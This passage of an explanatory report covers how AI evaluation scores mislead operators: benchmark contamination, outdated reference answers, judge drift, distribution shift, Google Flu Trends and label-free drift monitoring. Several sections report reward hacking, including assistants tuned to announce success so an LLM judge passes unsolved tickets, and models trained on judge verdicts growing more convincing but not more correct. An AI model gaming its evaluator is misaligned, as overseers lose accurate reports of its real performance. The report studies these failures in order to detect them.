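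METR's maintainers had found almost no wrongly rejected changes, but they judged particular changes that had failed the tests. OpenAI's engineers searched the hardest tasks for tests that could reject a correct solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of all the tasks were faulty, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found evidence of *test contamination*, meaning that test items or their answers are in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

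OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had seen the answers, so OpenAI used a judging model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The results are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores.

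OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Many tests barely checked the requested function, and one task's tests required incorrect behaviour.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reached a similar conclusion. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 percentage points of the top score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, while others might reward a model that remembers the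 original fix.

### How much contamination raises a score

A model that has seen a task might have solved it anyway, so exposure doesn't prove that its score is too high. Researchers have tried to measure how much exposure raises scores by comparing results on tasks the model has seen with results on tasks it hasn't.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models had to name the file containing a bug. Their accuracy was as high as 76% on SWE-benchVerified, but no higher than 53% on bugs from other projects. Those other bugs may simply have been harder to locate. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each benchmark task with a bug fix of similar size and date from the same project, and dropped every pair in which either description revealed the file.

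Across the 100 remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the comparison fixes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so chance could explain the gap. But the comparison fixes were also public, and if the models had trained on them too, the gap would understate the effect of exposure.

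*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removes the tasks it classes as contaminated and recalculates the scores. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, enough to lower a score of 75% to about 66%. Every entry lost more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but less than 10% on shorter tasks. This pattern fits the idea that models rely more on memory when a task is hard, but it would also appear if the removed tasks were easier than the rest.

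Writing new questions of the same kind avoids some of these problems, because no model can have memorised them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that did this with GSM8K, in which accuracy fell by up to 8%. The evidence of exposure is strong, but its effect on scores is uncertain and probably varies between models and tests.

The retailer's conversations can leak through its own software, even though they aren't on the public web. Yang, Qin and colleagues examined nine agent set-ups on a public leaderboard and confirmed that four had test material in the prompts, the examples or another part of the evaluation software. If the retailer's developers paste ten failed test conversations into the assistant's prompt as examples, its score may rise by two points without it getting better at other tickets.

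### Reference answers that go out of date

Reference answers that were correct when written can become wrong. A benchmark from 2023 gives China as the world's most populous country, but the correct answer is now India. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) selected questions whose answers change over time from five popular benchmarks and compared the stored answers with current ones found online.

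| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive answers out of date by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to what share of its answers are out of date, since the two benchmarks from 2019 have the highest and lowest shares. The figures are approximate because the automated search was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked.

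Outdated reference answers penalise the systems with the most current knowledge. The benchmarks marked up-to-date answers as wrong on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and benchmark. GPT-4o-mini was among the models that lost most from this. Suppose 30 of the retailer's 500 test conversations concern returns after 31 to 60 days, which it no longer accepts. An assistant that follows the new rule loses six percentage points that the old assistant keeps, so the update appears to make the assistant worse.

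An outdated source can also lead a model to give an outdated answer that an old test marks as correct. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage of text, and some of these passages are outdated. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the stored answers, by 2.7 points. With the passages, they matched the stored answers more often, by 12.2 points. Similarly, if the retailer's assistant read an old help article and gave a customer the old deadline, the old test would pass the wrong answer.

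To handle changing rules, Pinterest records which version of a policy each label belongs to. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of expert-labelled content, which the company uses to check the people and models that moderate its site. Pinterest regularly publishes new versions of the set and keeps the old ones unchanged. When it adds items, it favours content unlike what the set already contains. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that Pinterest also periodically relabels content to keep figures from different periods comparable.

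LinkedIn keeps its reference set small so that the set can be changed quickly. *SAGE* (Le, Lu et al., 2026) reports that experts label a few hundred search results and can update the set within hours of a policy change. A smaller set makes the scores less precise. With 300 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points.

LinkedIn also rechecks human labels that its judge disagrees with. In one search product, correcting the errors found this way raised *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, from 0.67 to 0.71. The labels became more accurate, but the new figure probably makes the judge look better than it is, because this check misses errors that the judge and the human labellers both make.

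### Scoring models that age

Some proxies are trained prediction models, such as a classifier that estimates from a chat whether the customer will need to write again. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) studied how the accuracy of prediction models changes after training. It used four types of model (linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks) and 32 datasets on flight delays, share prices, hospital waiting times and weather.

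For each of the 128 combinations of dataset and model type, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a random later date, and divided the error on that later data by the error at the time of training. They chose datasets without sudden jumps and models that predicted well at first. Accuracy still declined over time in 91% of the combinations.

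The decline took several forms. Some errors grew gradually, while others grew suddenly after a long stable period. One neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated, although linear regression on the same data remained accurate. In some cases the typical error changed little but the spread between good and bad predictions widened, so an operator who watched only the typical error would have missed the problem. Other errors rose and fell with the seasons, even for flight and hospital data that had no visible seasonal pattern.

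Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data often trigger ageing but don't fully explain it. However, a trained model *m* doesn't change, so its expected error on new cases, the average of (*m*(*x*) − *y*)², can rise only if the distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. A lasting decline must therefore come from an accumulation of small shifts, even if they aren't visible on a chart. They do show that the same shift can make one model much less accurate without affecting another. For example, a random forest can't predict a value above the highest one in its training data. If it is predicting a share price that climbs slowly, its error may stay low until the price passes that level, then grow quickly.

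The 91% figure may not apply to other kinds of data, because 26 of the 32 datasets concern flights or shares. The study also didn't test language models. Its examples of late failure are still a reason not to rely on one short trial. For instance, the trial of the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham was too short to detect a problem that begins after a year.

### Renewing a test

The most direct protection against contamination is to write new items and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this, although it is expensive, and advises anyone who publishes a benchmark to protect the files with a password. Publishers can also add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. A contamination check needs a date because a later web crawl can contaminate a benchmark that is clean today, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points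 out.

Keeping a benchmark private doesn't stop systems from improving until they all pass it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only 4 of their 60 were private. They recommend larger tests, harder items and regular replacement. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

The retailer can deal with outdated answers by giving every stored answer an expiry date and having staff review it by then. Suppose 2% of the answers go out of date each month. After a year without a review, about 22% would be wrong (1 − 0.98¹²). If staff checked every answer every three months, the share would never exceed 6%. When the retailer changes a policy itself, it should relabel the affected conversations immediately.

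The main drawback of renewing a test is that new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. Suppose the old assistant scored 95% on the old test, and its replacement scores 85% on a new test of 500 conversations. The replacement may be worse, or the new test may be harder. If the tests share 100 conversations, of which the old assistant passed 95 and the new one passes 96, the new test is probably harder. But this comparison is imprecise, because the difference between two scores on 100 items has a margin of error of about six points.

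Sharing more items makes the comparison more precise but keeps more old items in use, and some of those may have leaked. If the new assistant was trained on the shared conversations, it will score higher on them than its ability warrants. The retailer will then think the new test is harder than it is and overestimate the assistant's progress. Shared items that every assistant passes don't help the comparison, so the retailer should keep some that its current assistant fails.

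A better method is to run the old system on the new test while the old system is still available. Epoch AI did something similar in February 2026, when it upgraded the software it used to run SWE-bench Verified and scores rose significantly. It retested key models, and its main chart now shows only results from after the upgrade.

### Retiring a test

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, for instance once the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because a near-perfect score on a sound test may mean that systems have mastered the task.

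Once a test is saturated, the retailer can stop using it to choose between assistants but still run it before each release. A fall from 95% to 85% would be a clear sign that an update had broken something.

Vendrow and colleagues argue that developers tend to abandon tests too early, when models score 90–95% and nobody knows whether the remaining errors are the models' mistakes or faults in the tests. They propose correcting old tests until a perfect score is possible and then using them to measure reliability. Even if the retailer corrects all 500 stored answers and the assistant passes every conversation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.6%, or six in every 1,000 tickets like those in the test.

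## How can the failures be told apart, and which remedy fits which?

When an operator's score no longer matches what its staff see, the operator has to find the cause before repairing anything, because the right remedy for one failure can make another worse. Bringing back the old assistant won't help if the retailer's judge has started grading the same answers more harshly. And if the assistant has learned to get good verdicts without giving better answers, more training on those verdicts will make the problem worse.

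| | Gaming | Version drift | Distribution shift | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training, prompt tuning or an agent selects for the score | An update to the model, prompt, software or judge | Customers ask for different things, or the right answers change | The test stays the same while systems improve, items leak or facts change |
| Onset | Gradual during tuning, sudden if a tuned version goes live | Usually sudden, on the date of the update | Sudden or gradual | Usually gradual, sudden if a policy changes |
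| Usual direction of the score | Up | Up or down | Often down, but by less than the true rate | Flat or up |
| What reveals it | Passes rise while staff find fewer solved tickets | The same replies get new scores, or the same questions get new replies | The mix of tickets has changed, or accuracy differs by type | Labels based on current rules contradict the stored answers |
| Remedy | Close the loophole, undo the tuning, and select on a measure that nobody has tuned against | Compare old and new versions side by side, then recalibrate, re-score or roll back | Label new cases, then reweight, retrain or restrict use | Correct or replace the outdated items |
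| Remedy that makes it worse | Retraining on the same score | Rolling back the assistant when the judge has changed | Retraining on unchecked verdicts about the new cases | Tuning the assistant to match the old answers |

Timing is a useful clue only if the operator keeps a dated record of its updates, and even then it can mislead. A prompt that developers have tuned against the judge goes live on a particular day, so gaming can look exactly like version drift on a chart. The direction of the score change isn't decisive either. An assistant that follows a new rule loses points on a decayed test, so its score can fall when it improves.

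### Four failures with the same starting point

Suppose each failure starts from the same 1,000 tickets, of which the assistant solves 800. The judge passes 95% of solved tickets and 20% of unsolved ones, so the score matches the true solve rate of 80%.

In the gaming case, developers tune the prompt against the judge until the assistant ends every reply by announcing success. It now solves only 60% of tickets, and the judge passes 70% of the unsolved ones. The score rises to

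0.95 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.28 = 85%.

In the version-drift case, the retailer switches to the stricter judge described earlier, which passes 70% of tickets although the assistant still solves 80%.

In the shift case, the retailer starts selling phone contracts, and questions about them soon make up 30% of traffic. The assistant solves half of these and the judge passes three quarters. Nothing changes for the other 70%, so

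true rate = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 71%

score = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 78.5%.

In the decay case, a new returns policy makes 80 of the assistant's 800 correct answers wrong, which lowers the true rate to 72%. The judge compares replies with reference answers that still state the old policy, so the score stays at 80%. The change in the right answers is a distribution shift, but the outdated references keep it from showing in the score.

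| Case | Solved | Passed by the judge | Passed but unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 800 | 40 (5% of passes) |
| Gaming | 600 | 850 | 280 (33%) |
| New judge | 800 | 700 | 20 (3%) |
| Shift | 710 | 785 | about 110 (14%) |
| Decay | 720 | 800 | 116 (15%) |

The last column assumes that the judge still passes 95% of correctly solved phone questions and 95% of the replies that the new policy has made wrong.

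The score falls noticeably only in the case where customers are no worse off. Two samples of 1,000 tickets can differ by 3.5 points by chance, so nobody would notice the drop to 78.5%, while the rise to 85% looks like a real improvement. A manager who relied on the score alone would reward the gaming, reverse a harmless change of judge and miss the other two failures.

### Finding the cause in four steps

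The retailer should first have the current judge re-score its anchor set of stored replies, since only a change in the judge can move those scores beyond ordinary noise. Skipping this step, or using too few replies, can lead the retailer to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system. In one of Li's experiments, the judge became much harsher while the system stayed the same. With only 50 stored items, and one re-scoring for every 20 new items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

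The retailer can measure ordinary noise by scoring the same replies twice with the same judge. Zhang and Yang did this with research proposals. A new judge version changed which proposals ranked in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than a second run of the same version did. One new judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed anchor set but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals. The stored replies should therefore resemble normal traffic, or the retailer may overestimate the effect of a new judge.

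This first step assumes that the human labels on the stored replies are still right. If the retailer gives its judge the new returns policy, the judge will disagree with labels based on the old one and appear faulty when it is correct. For this reason, Li recommends refreshing the anchor set periodically.

The second step is to replay old questions through the current assistant and score the replies with a judge that hasn't changed. The retailer needs to use a copy of its payments database, so that the replay doesn't send customers real refunds. It should also run each question several times, because the assistant's replies vary. A lasting change in the results means the assistant or its software has changed. But this step can't show whether the change is an improvement. In the gaming case, the replayed questions score 85%, as they might after a genuine improvement.

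A replay also misses faults that occur only in live tools. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system whose customer profile service began to time out. The system fell back on cached or default values, and wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures. A replay that used stored profiles would not have reproduced the timeouts.

Next, the retailer compares current traffic with traffic from when it last checked the judge. It should break down the volume and the score by ticket type, language and length. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while separate monitors for each topic did. The comparison would immediately reveal the phone contracts but not the new returns policy, because customers still ask the same questions about returns.

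Finally, staff label a fresh random sample of tickets using the current rules. The sample has to include tickets that the judge passed, because the failures it missed are among them.

| Step | Before | Gaming | New judge | Shift | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score stored replies | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Replay old questions | 80% | 85% | 80% with the old judge | 80% | 80% |
| Compare traffic | No phone questions | No change | No change | 30% phone questions | No change |
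| Label a fresh sample | 80% solved | 60% | 80% | 71% | 72% |

The first three steps use mostly computing time, so it makes sense to do them first, but they can't show that the system is free of failures, because all three miss the decay case. The labels are needed to detect that failure and to distinguish gaming from real progress.

The retailer should also keep checking after it finds one cause. When alarms about the judge and the system occur close together, Li's rule always blames the judge, because a changed judge makes the alarm about the system unreliable. The system may have failed too, so the retailer should deal with the judge and then repeat the other steps.

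Banks face a similar problem when a credit model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains the decline, then tests for covariate shift, and attributes whatever remains to the model. That remainder needs careful handling because, at the retailer, it could include the effects of gaming, a new judge or outdated references, none of which the first two tests would detect.

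*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a decline in the true rate into two parts. It compares old and new results on the kinds of input that occur in both periods, which isolates any change in the relation between inputs and right answers. The rest of the decline comes from inputs that have become more or less common. In the retailer's shift case, the success rate on the old ticket types is unchanged, so all nine lost points come from the new questions. In the decay case, the questions are the same, so all eight lost points come from the changed answers. New examples of phone questions would help with the shift but not the decay.

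### What the false passes have in common

Once staff have labelled a sample, the tickets that the judge wrongly passed are the best evidence of the cause. In the shift case, phone contracts account for 30% of traffic but about three quarters of the false passes. In the decay case, about two thirds of the false passes concern the changed returns policy. Gaming tends to produce similar wording across topics, since a phrase that makes the judge more likely to pass a ticket works as well for a lost parcel as for a disputed refund.

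*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, reports that a system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reached a 100% pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases by exploiting the judge, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline. The study also found outputs that mimicked the judge's phrasing.

The assistant may use a shared phrase in good replies too, so the phrase alone doesn't prove gaming. The retailer can test for gaming by deleting the announcement of success from a set of unsolved tickets and re-scoring them. If the pass rate falls from 70% towards 20%, the judge was relying on the phrase. The retailer should also delete a neutral sentence of similar length from the same replies, since any edit may change a score. Zhang and Yang needed this kind of control when they gave two versions of a judge the same relevant facts to see whether their scores would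 converge. A packet of irrelevant facts brought the scores closer together than the relevant ones did.

These patterns can overlap. A tuned assistant may exploit the judge mainly on phone contracts, where the judge is weakest, and the false passes would then look like the result of a shift in traffic. Replaying old questions helps separate the two explanations, because a shift in traffic can't affect the assistant's replies to them.

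### When the usual remedy backfires

Retraining is a common response to a falling score, but how much it helps depends on the labels. Suppose the retailer trains its assistant on replies that the judge has passed. Failures make up 5% of those examples at the starting point and 33% after gaming. Most of the later failures contain the phrase that misled the judge, so retraining would reinforce the trick. In the shift case, more than a third of the approved replies about phone contracts are wrong, so retraining on them would teach the assistant bad answers to the questions it needs help with.

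Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of such a loop on Qwen3 models. The models answered school mathematics problems with their reasoning suppressed and were trained on the verdicts of a judge that had no reference answer. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Even if the judge passed every correct answer, it must have passed about 92% of the wrong ones by the end.

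In Zhou's experiments, neither stronger judges nor prompts that told the judge to recompute the answer solved the problem. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers even when all three had to agree, and training against the panel failed too. Training worked when the reward didn't depend on the judge's response to the answer it was shown. Mathematics without written reasoning is unusually hard to judge, so the retailer's judge might do better. Still, a second language model's agreement is weak evidence that nobody has gamed the first one.

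Rewriting the judge's instructions can also bring little improvement. Wahi spent six rounds calibrating a judge of code quality against expert labels for 54 code repositories. Tighter definitions, caps on the score for known defects and step-by-step checks did not raise agreement beyond a ceiling. The sixth round kept the criteria but made the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points, to 52%. That gain amounts to five repositories, and the judge still disagreed with the experts on almost half of the 54. The tuning had also fitted the judge more closely to the ten calibration cases than to the experts' judgement in general, so a repaired judge needs testing on fresh labels.

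For distribution shift, retraining is often right but can come too early or too late. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining whenever a statistical detector reported a change in the data. In one dataset, one detector never reported a change, so the model was never retrained. In another, two detectors were so sensitive that they used more energy than the fixed schedule, and one of them sometimes lowered the model's AUC by 1%. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions until its replacement is live. The retailer would do better to send phone questions to staff in the meantime.

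In the decay case, the score drops when the retailer puts the new returns policy into the prompt. A developer who then edits the prompt until the score recovers will restore the old policy, so the developer has to update the references first.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the best-documented failure of a proxy, probably failed for several reasons at once, and Google's first repair addressed only one of them. Launched in 2008, it used the frequency of certain Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with a delay. In February 2013, the journal Nature reported that Flu Trends' estimates were more than double the CDC's. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues analysed the failure a year later in *The Parable of Google Flu*, published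 in Science.

Part of the problem existed from the start. Google had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. This method was likely to select terms that merely rise in winter. The original model missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. Google then updated the model, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

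The Science paper considers changes to Google's search engine a likely cause of the later errors, which would make them a case of version drift. Google began to suggest additional searches in 2011 and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms in 2012. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. The researchers found no sign that anyone had manipulated the searches, so gaming was probably not involved.

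Google's engineers had a different explanation, a form of distribution shift. They believed that heavy media coverage in the winter of 2012–13 had prompted worried people to search. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubted that this was the main cause. The estimate for the first week of 2012, a year before the reported failure, was already about 65% above the CDC's. Google had overlooked this error because it measured errors in percentage points, and errors measured that way look small when few people are ill. Earlier media panics about bird flu and swine flu had also not caused comparable errors.

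Google nevertheless adjusted the model to dampen spikes in searches during heavy media coverage, and also changed its statistical method. The next season's errors were smaller, but the estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether the model now tracked flu better or just produced lower numbers. They warned that the adjustment might hide real cases when a severe flu season attracts heavy coverage.

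Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. Even Google could not have fully recreated past search behaviour, because the search engine's suggestions influence what people type. The evidence for each cause therefore remains circumstantial.

A remedy that didn't depend on the diagnosis worked better. Lazer and colleagues combined the new model's estimates with recent CDC figures and the model's own recent errors, which cut the average error from 0.211 to 0.085 percentage points. Thirty weeks of national data were too few for that difference to be statistically significant, but the improvement across regions was significant. Kandula and Shaman applied a similar correction to several seasons in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019), published four years after Google ended the service. It reduced the mean squared error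 by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's first figures for each week, which are incomplete because some doctors report late.

The retailer could do the same by labelling a small sample every week and adjusting the published score by the average recent error. That would give managers a more accurate number while the investigation continues. The adjustment would not solve any more tickets, and it would lag behind a sudden change.

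### How often failures are silent

A failure is *silent* if every signal the operator monitors stays in its normal range. The retailer's shift and decay cases are silent, and its gaming case is worse because the signal improves. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) used 50 incidents to try to estimate how common such failures are. Of these, 36 came from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and company reports. Bajaj constructed the other 14 as composites of anonymised patterns and excluded them from the main count. In 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%), no alert had fired, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem.

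That share is a weak estimate for AI systems in general. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation system itself, which count as silent by definition in Bajaj's scheme. Without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which dates from 1999 and is not a language model. Bajaj was the only person to label which failures were silent. A second expert classified 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all of them, but didn't check whether they were silent.

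The selection of cases could bias the figure in either direction. Failures that are repaired quickly after an alert rarely end up in court, so public records probably contain too few failures that monitoring caught. But those records also leave out every failure that nobody has discovered.

Records from cloud services avoid some of this bias because they include ordinary incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people such as engineers and customers, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. An incident that a person reports isn't necessarily silent in the strict sense, since a monitor may have detected it later.

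Pandey listed seven ways in which AI agents fail in continuous use, including early mistakes that later steps build on, tools that return outdated data, and outputs that become more and more alike. Pandey judged that none of five standard measures and benchmarks would detect more than two of these failures, and those only partly or late. All five would miss the same four failures entirely.

The ratings are Pandey's own judgement, and two of the five, AgentBench and MT-Bench, are fixed benchmarks that nobody would expect to detect a fault in live traffic. The experiments used synthetic data. In one, a system's outputs shrank from 20 categories to 3 while accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%, but Pandey had built the data so that accuracy would stay flat. The experiment therefore shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. The two studies aren't fully independent,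 because Pandey was the second expert in Bajaj's check.

The retailer can collect better evidence about its own system by recording how it discovered each failure. If staff find most failures by labelling tickets and the alerts catch few, the retailer needs different alerts or more labels.

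## What can monitoring detect without knowing the right answers?

The labels that would expose a silent failure often arrive late or never. A customer told that a refund is coming finds out days later whether the money came. Cardholders can take weeks to report a fraudulent payment, and some clinical outcomes take years to appear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its confirmed outcome the *blind period*. Some outcomes never appear because somebody acted on the prediction. If a bank blocks a suspicious payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

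During the blind period, operators can watch signals that need no labels.

| Signal | What the retailer could track | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ticket types, languages, length of messages | A new right answer to an old question |
| Outputs | Length of replies, share of refunds approved, the judge's pass rate | Replies that look the same as before but are now wrong |
| Confidence | How sure the assistant or the judge is | Confident mistakes |
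| Disagreement | How often two judges give different verdicts | Mistakes that both judges make |
| User behaviour | Retries, requests for a person, edits that staff make to drafts | Customers who give up, or who don't know the answer is wrong |

User behaviour comes closest to what the retailer wants to know, but it is slow and hard to interpret. A rise in requests for a human agent may mean that the assistant has got worse, or it may follow a policy change, a holiday or a staff shortage. If staff correct the refund amount in a draft, the edit is almost a label of the right answer, but a change to the greeting is much less informative. One participant in the workshops that informed the report by Rao and colleagues expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Retries avoid this response bias because the software records them for every user.

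Early outcomes can also help estimate the total number of failures. Suppose 60% of customers whose refund fails normally complain within three days. If 30 have complained after three days, the retailer can estimate that about 50 refunds failed. Solozobov warns that this kind of estimate goes wrong if the time people take to report problems changes.

### Measuring a change in traffic

The *population stability index* (PSI), a common measure in finance, compares the shares of traffic in a set of categories at two times. If *e* is a category's earlier share and *a* is its present share, then

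PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*).

A category adds nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. Suppose 70% of the retailer's tickets were in English, 20% in Spanish and 10% in French, and the shares are now 50%, 20% and 30%. Then

PSI = (−0.20) ln(0.50/0.70) + 0 + 0.20 ln(0.30/0.10) = 0.067 + 0 + 0.220 ≈ 0.29.

Many operators treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, so this change would set off an alarm. The threshold is a convention, and Solozobov points out that it has no theoretical basis or known error rate. The PSI also depends on how the operator draws the categories. If the retailer merged Spanish and French into "other languages", the same change would give a PSI of 0.17 and no alarm. Small samples can cause false alarms. With ten categories and 100 tickets from each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. The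 retailer would do better to calculate the PSI between many pairs of ordinary past weeks and set its alarm above nearly all of those values.

Even a well-chosen threshold can't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The change in languages has a PSI of 0.29 regardless of how well the assistant handles each language. It lowers the overall success rate by ten points if the assistant solves 90% of English tickets but only 40% of French ones, and does no harm if the assistant handles every language equally well.

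To check whether the distribution of a number such as message length has changed between two periods, operators can use the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. For each length, it compares the share of messages up to that length in the two periods, then takes the largest gap. If 60% of messages used to have at most 50 words and 45% do now, the gap there is 0.15. With 1,000 messages from each period, a gap of about 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 from each, a gap of about 0.006 is enough, so a busy service will get alarms about changes too small to matter.

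Word counts capture little of what customers' messages mean, but a language model can convert each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. A *kernel* test then scores the similarity of every pair of messages. If pairs from the same period are on average more similar than pairs from different periods, the messages have changed. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, the operator shuffles the messages between the two periods many times and repeats the calculation.

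A kernel test could detect questions about a new product without anyone defining a category for them. But it would probably miss a change from "I bought this 25 days ago" to "I bought this 45 days ago", even though the difference determines whether the customer can return the item. Solozobov cites a benchmark of more than 2,700 experimental configurations in which no single detector performed best across all kinds and speeds of drift.

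### The cost of looking every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one day in 20 when nothing has changed. If the retailer runs it daily and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

With ten such charts, the retailer should expect about 15 false alarms a month, and its staff will soon ignore them. It could instead run each daily test at a level of 0.17%, which keeps the risk of any false alarm on one chart below 5% over 30 days. But this makes each test less sensitive, and the guarantee covers only those 30 days.

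*Sequential tests* let an operator check the data as often as they like. One family, *conformal test martingales*, treats monitoring as a series of bets that something has changed, as Li's test for a changed judge does. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how the bets work.

1. The operator scores how strange each new item is, for instance by how far a prediction was from the true value.
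2. It calculates *p*, the share of items, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. A bet on strange items multiplies the stake by 1 + (0.5 − *p*). An item with *p* = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and one with *p* = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1.
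4. The operator raises an alarm when the stake reaches a chosen multiple of its starting value. As in Li's test, a multiple of 100 limits the risk of a false alarm to 1%.

Fourteen items in a row with *p* = 0.1 would be enough to set off that alarm.

An ordinary test of this kind raises an alarm after any lasting change, even a harmless one. WATCH reduces this problem by running a second test alongside the main one that checks only the inputs. When the input test detects a change, the main test starts to give more weight to old items that resemble the new ones, so that a mild change in the mix of inputs doesn't set off an alarm. If both tests then detect a change, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for the weights to correct. If only the main test detects one, the right answers have probably changed.

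In an experiment on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs in a way that did not make the predictions less reliable. The ordinary test raised an alarm and WATCH did not. They also changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets. WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 items to detect the change, while a method that tracked prediction failures directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, needed 537, 603 and 803. A version of WATCH that allows an average of one false alarm per 20,000 items detected the changes slightly sooner, after an average of 102, 156 and 143 items.

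The main test needs the true value for every item, so these results don't show what an operator can detect without labels. If the retailer's staff labelled 20 tickets a day, they would need about six days to label 116. Only the test on inputs runs without labels, and by itself it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

Other researchers have tried to make that distinction without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, a method designed not to raise an alarm when a shift doesn't reduce accuracy. Its false-alarm rate was low in tests on medical and image data. According to the paper, earlier methods based on shifts in the data or disagreement between models offer no guarantee against these false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method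 that also tests for an excessive rise in a model's errors instead of any change in its data, and that limits the false alarms from repeated checks.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal performance

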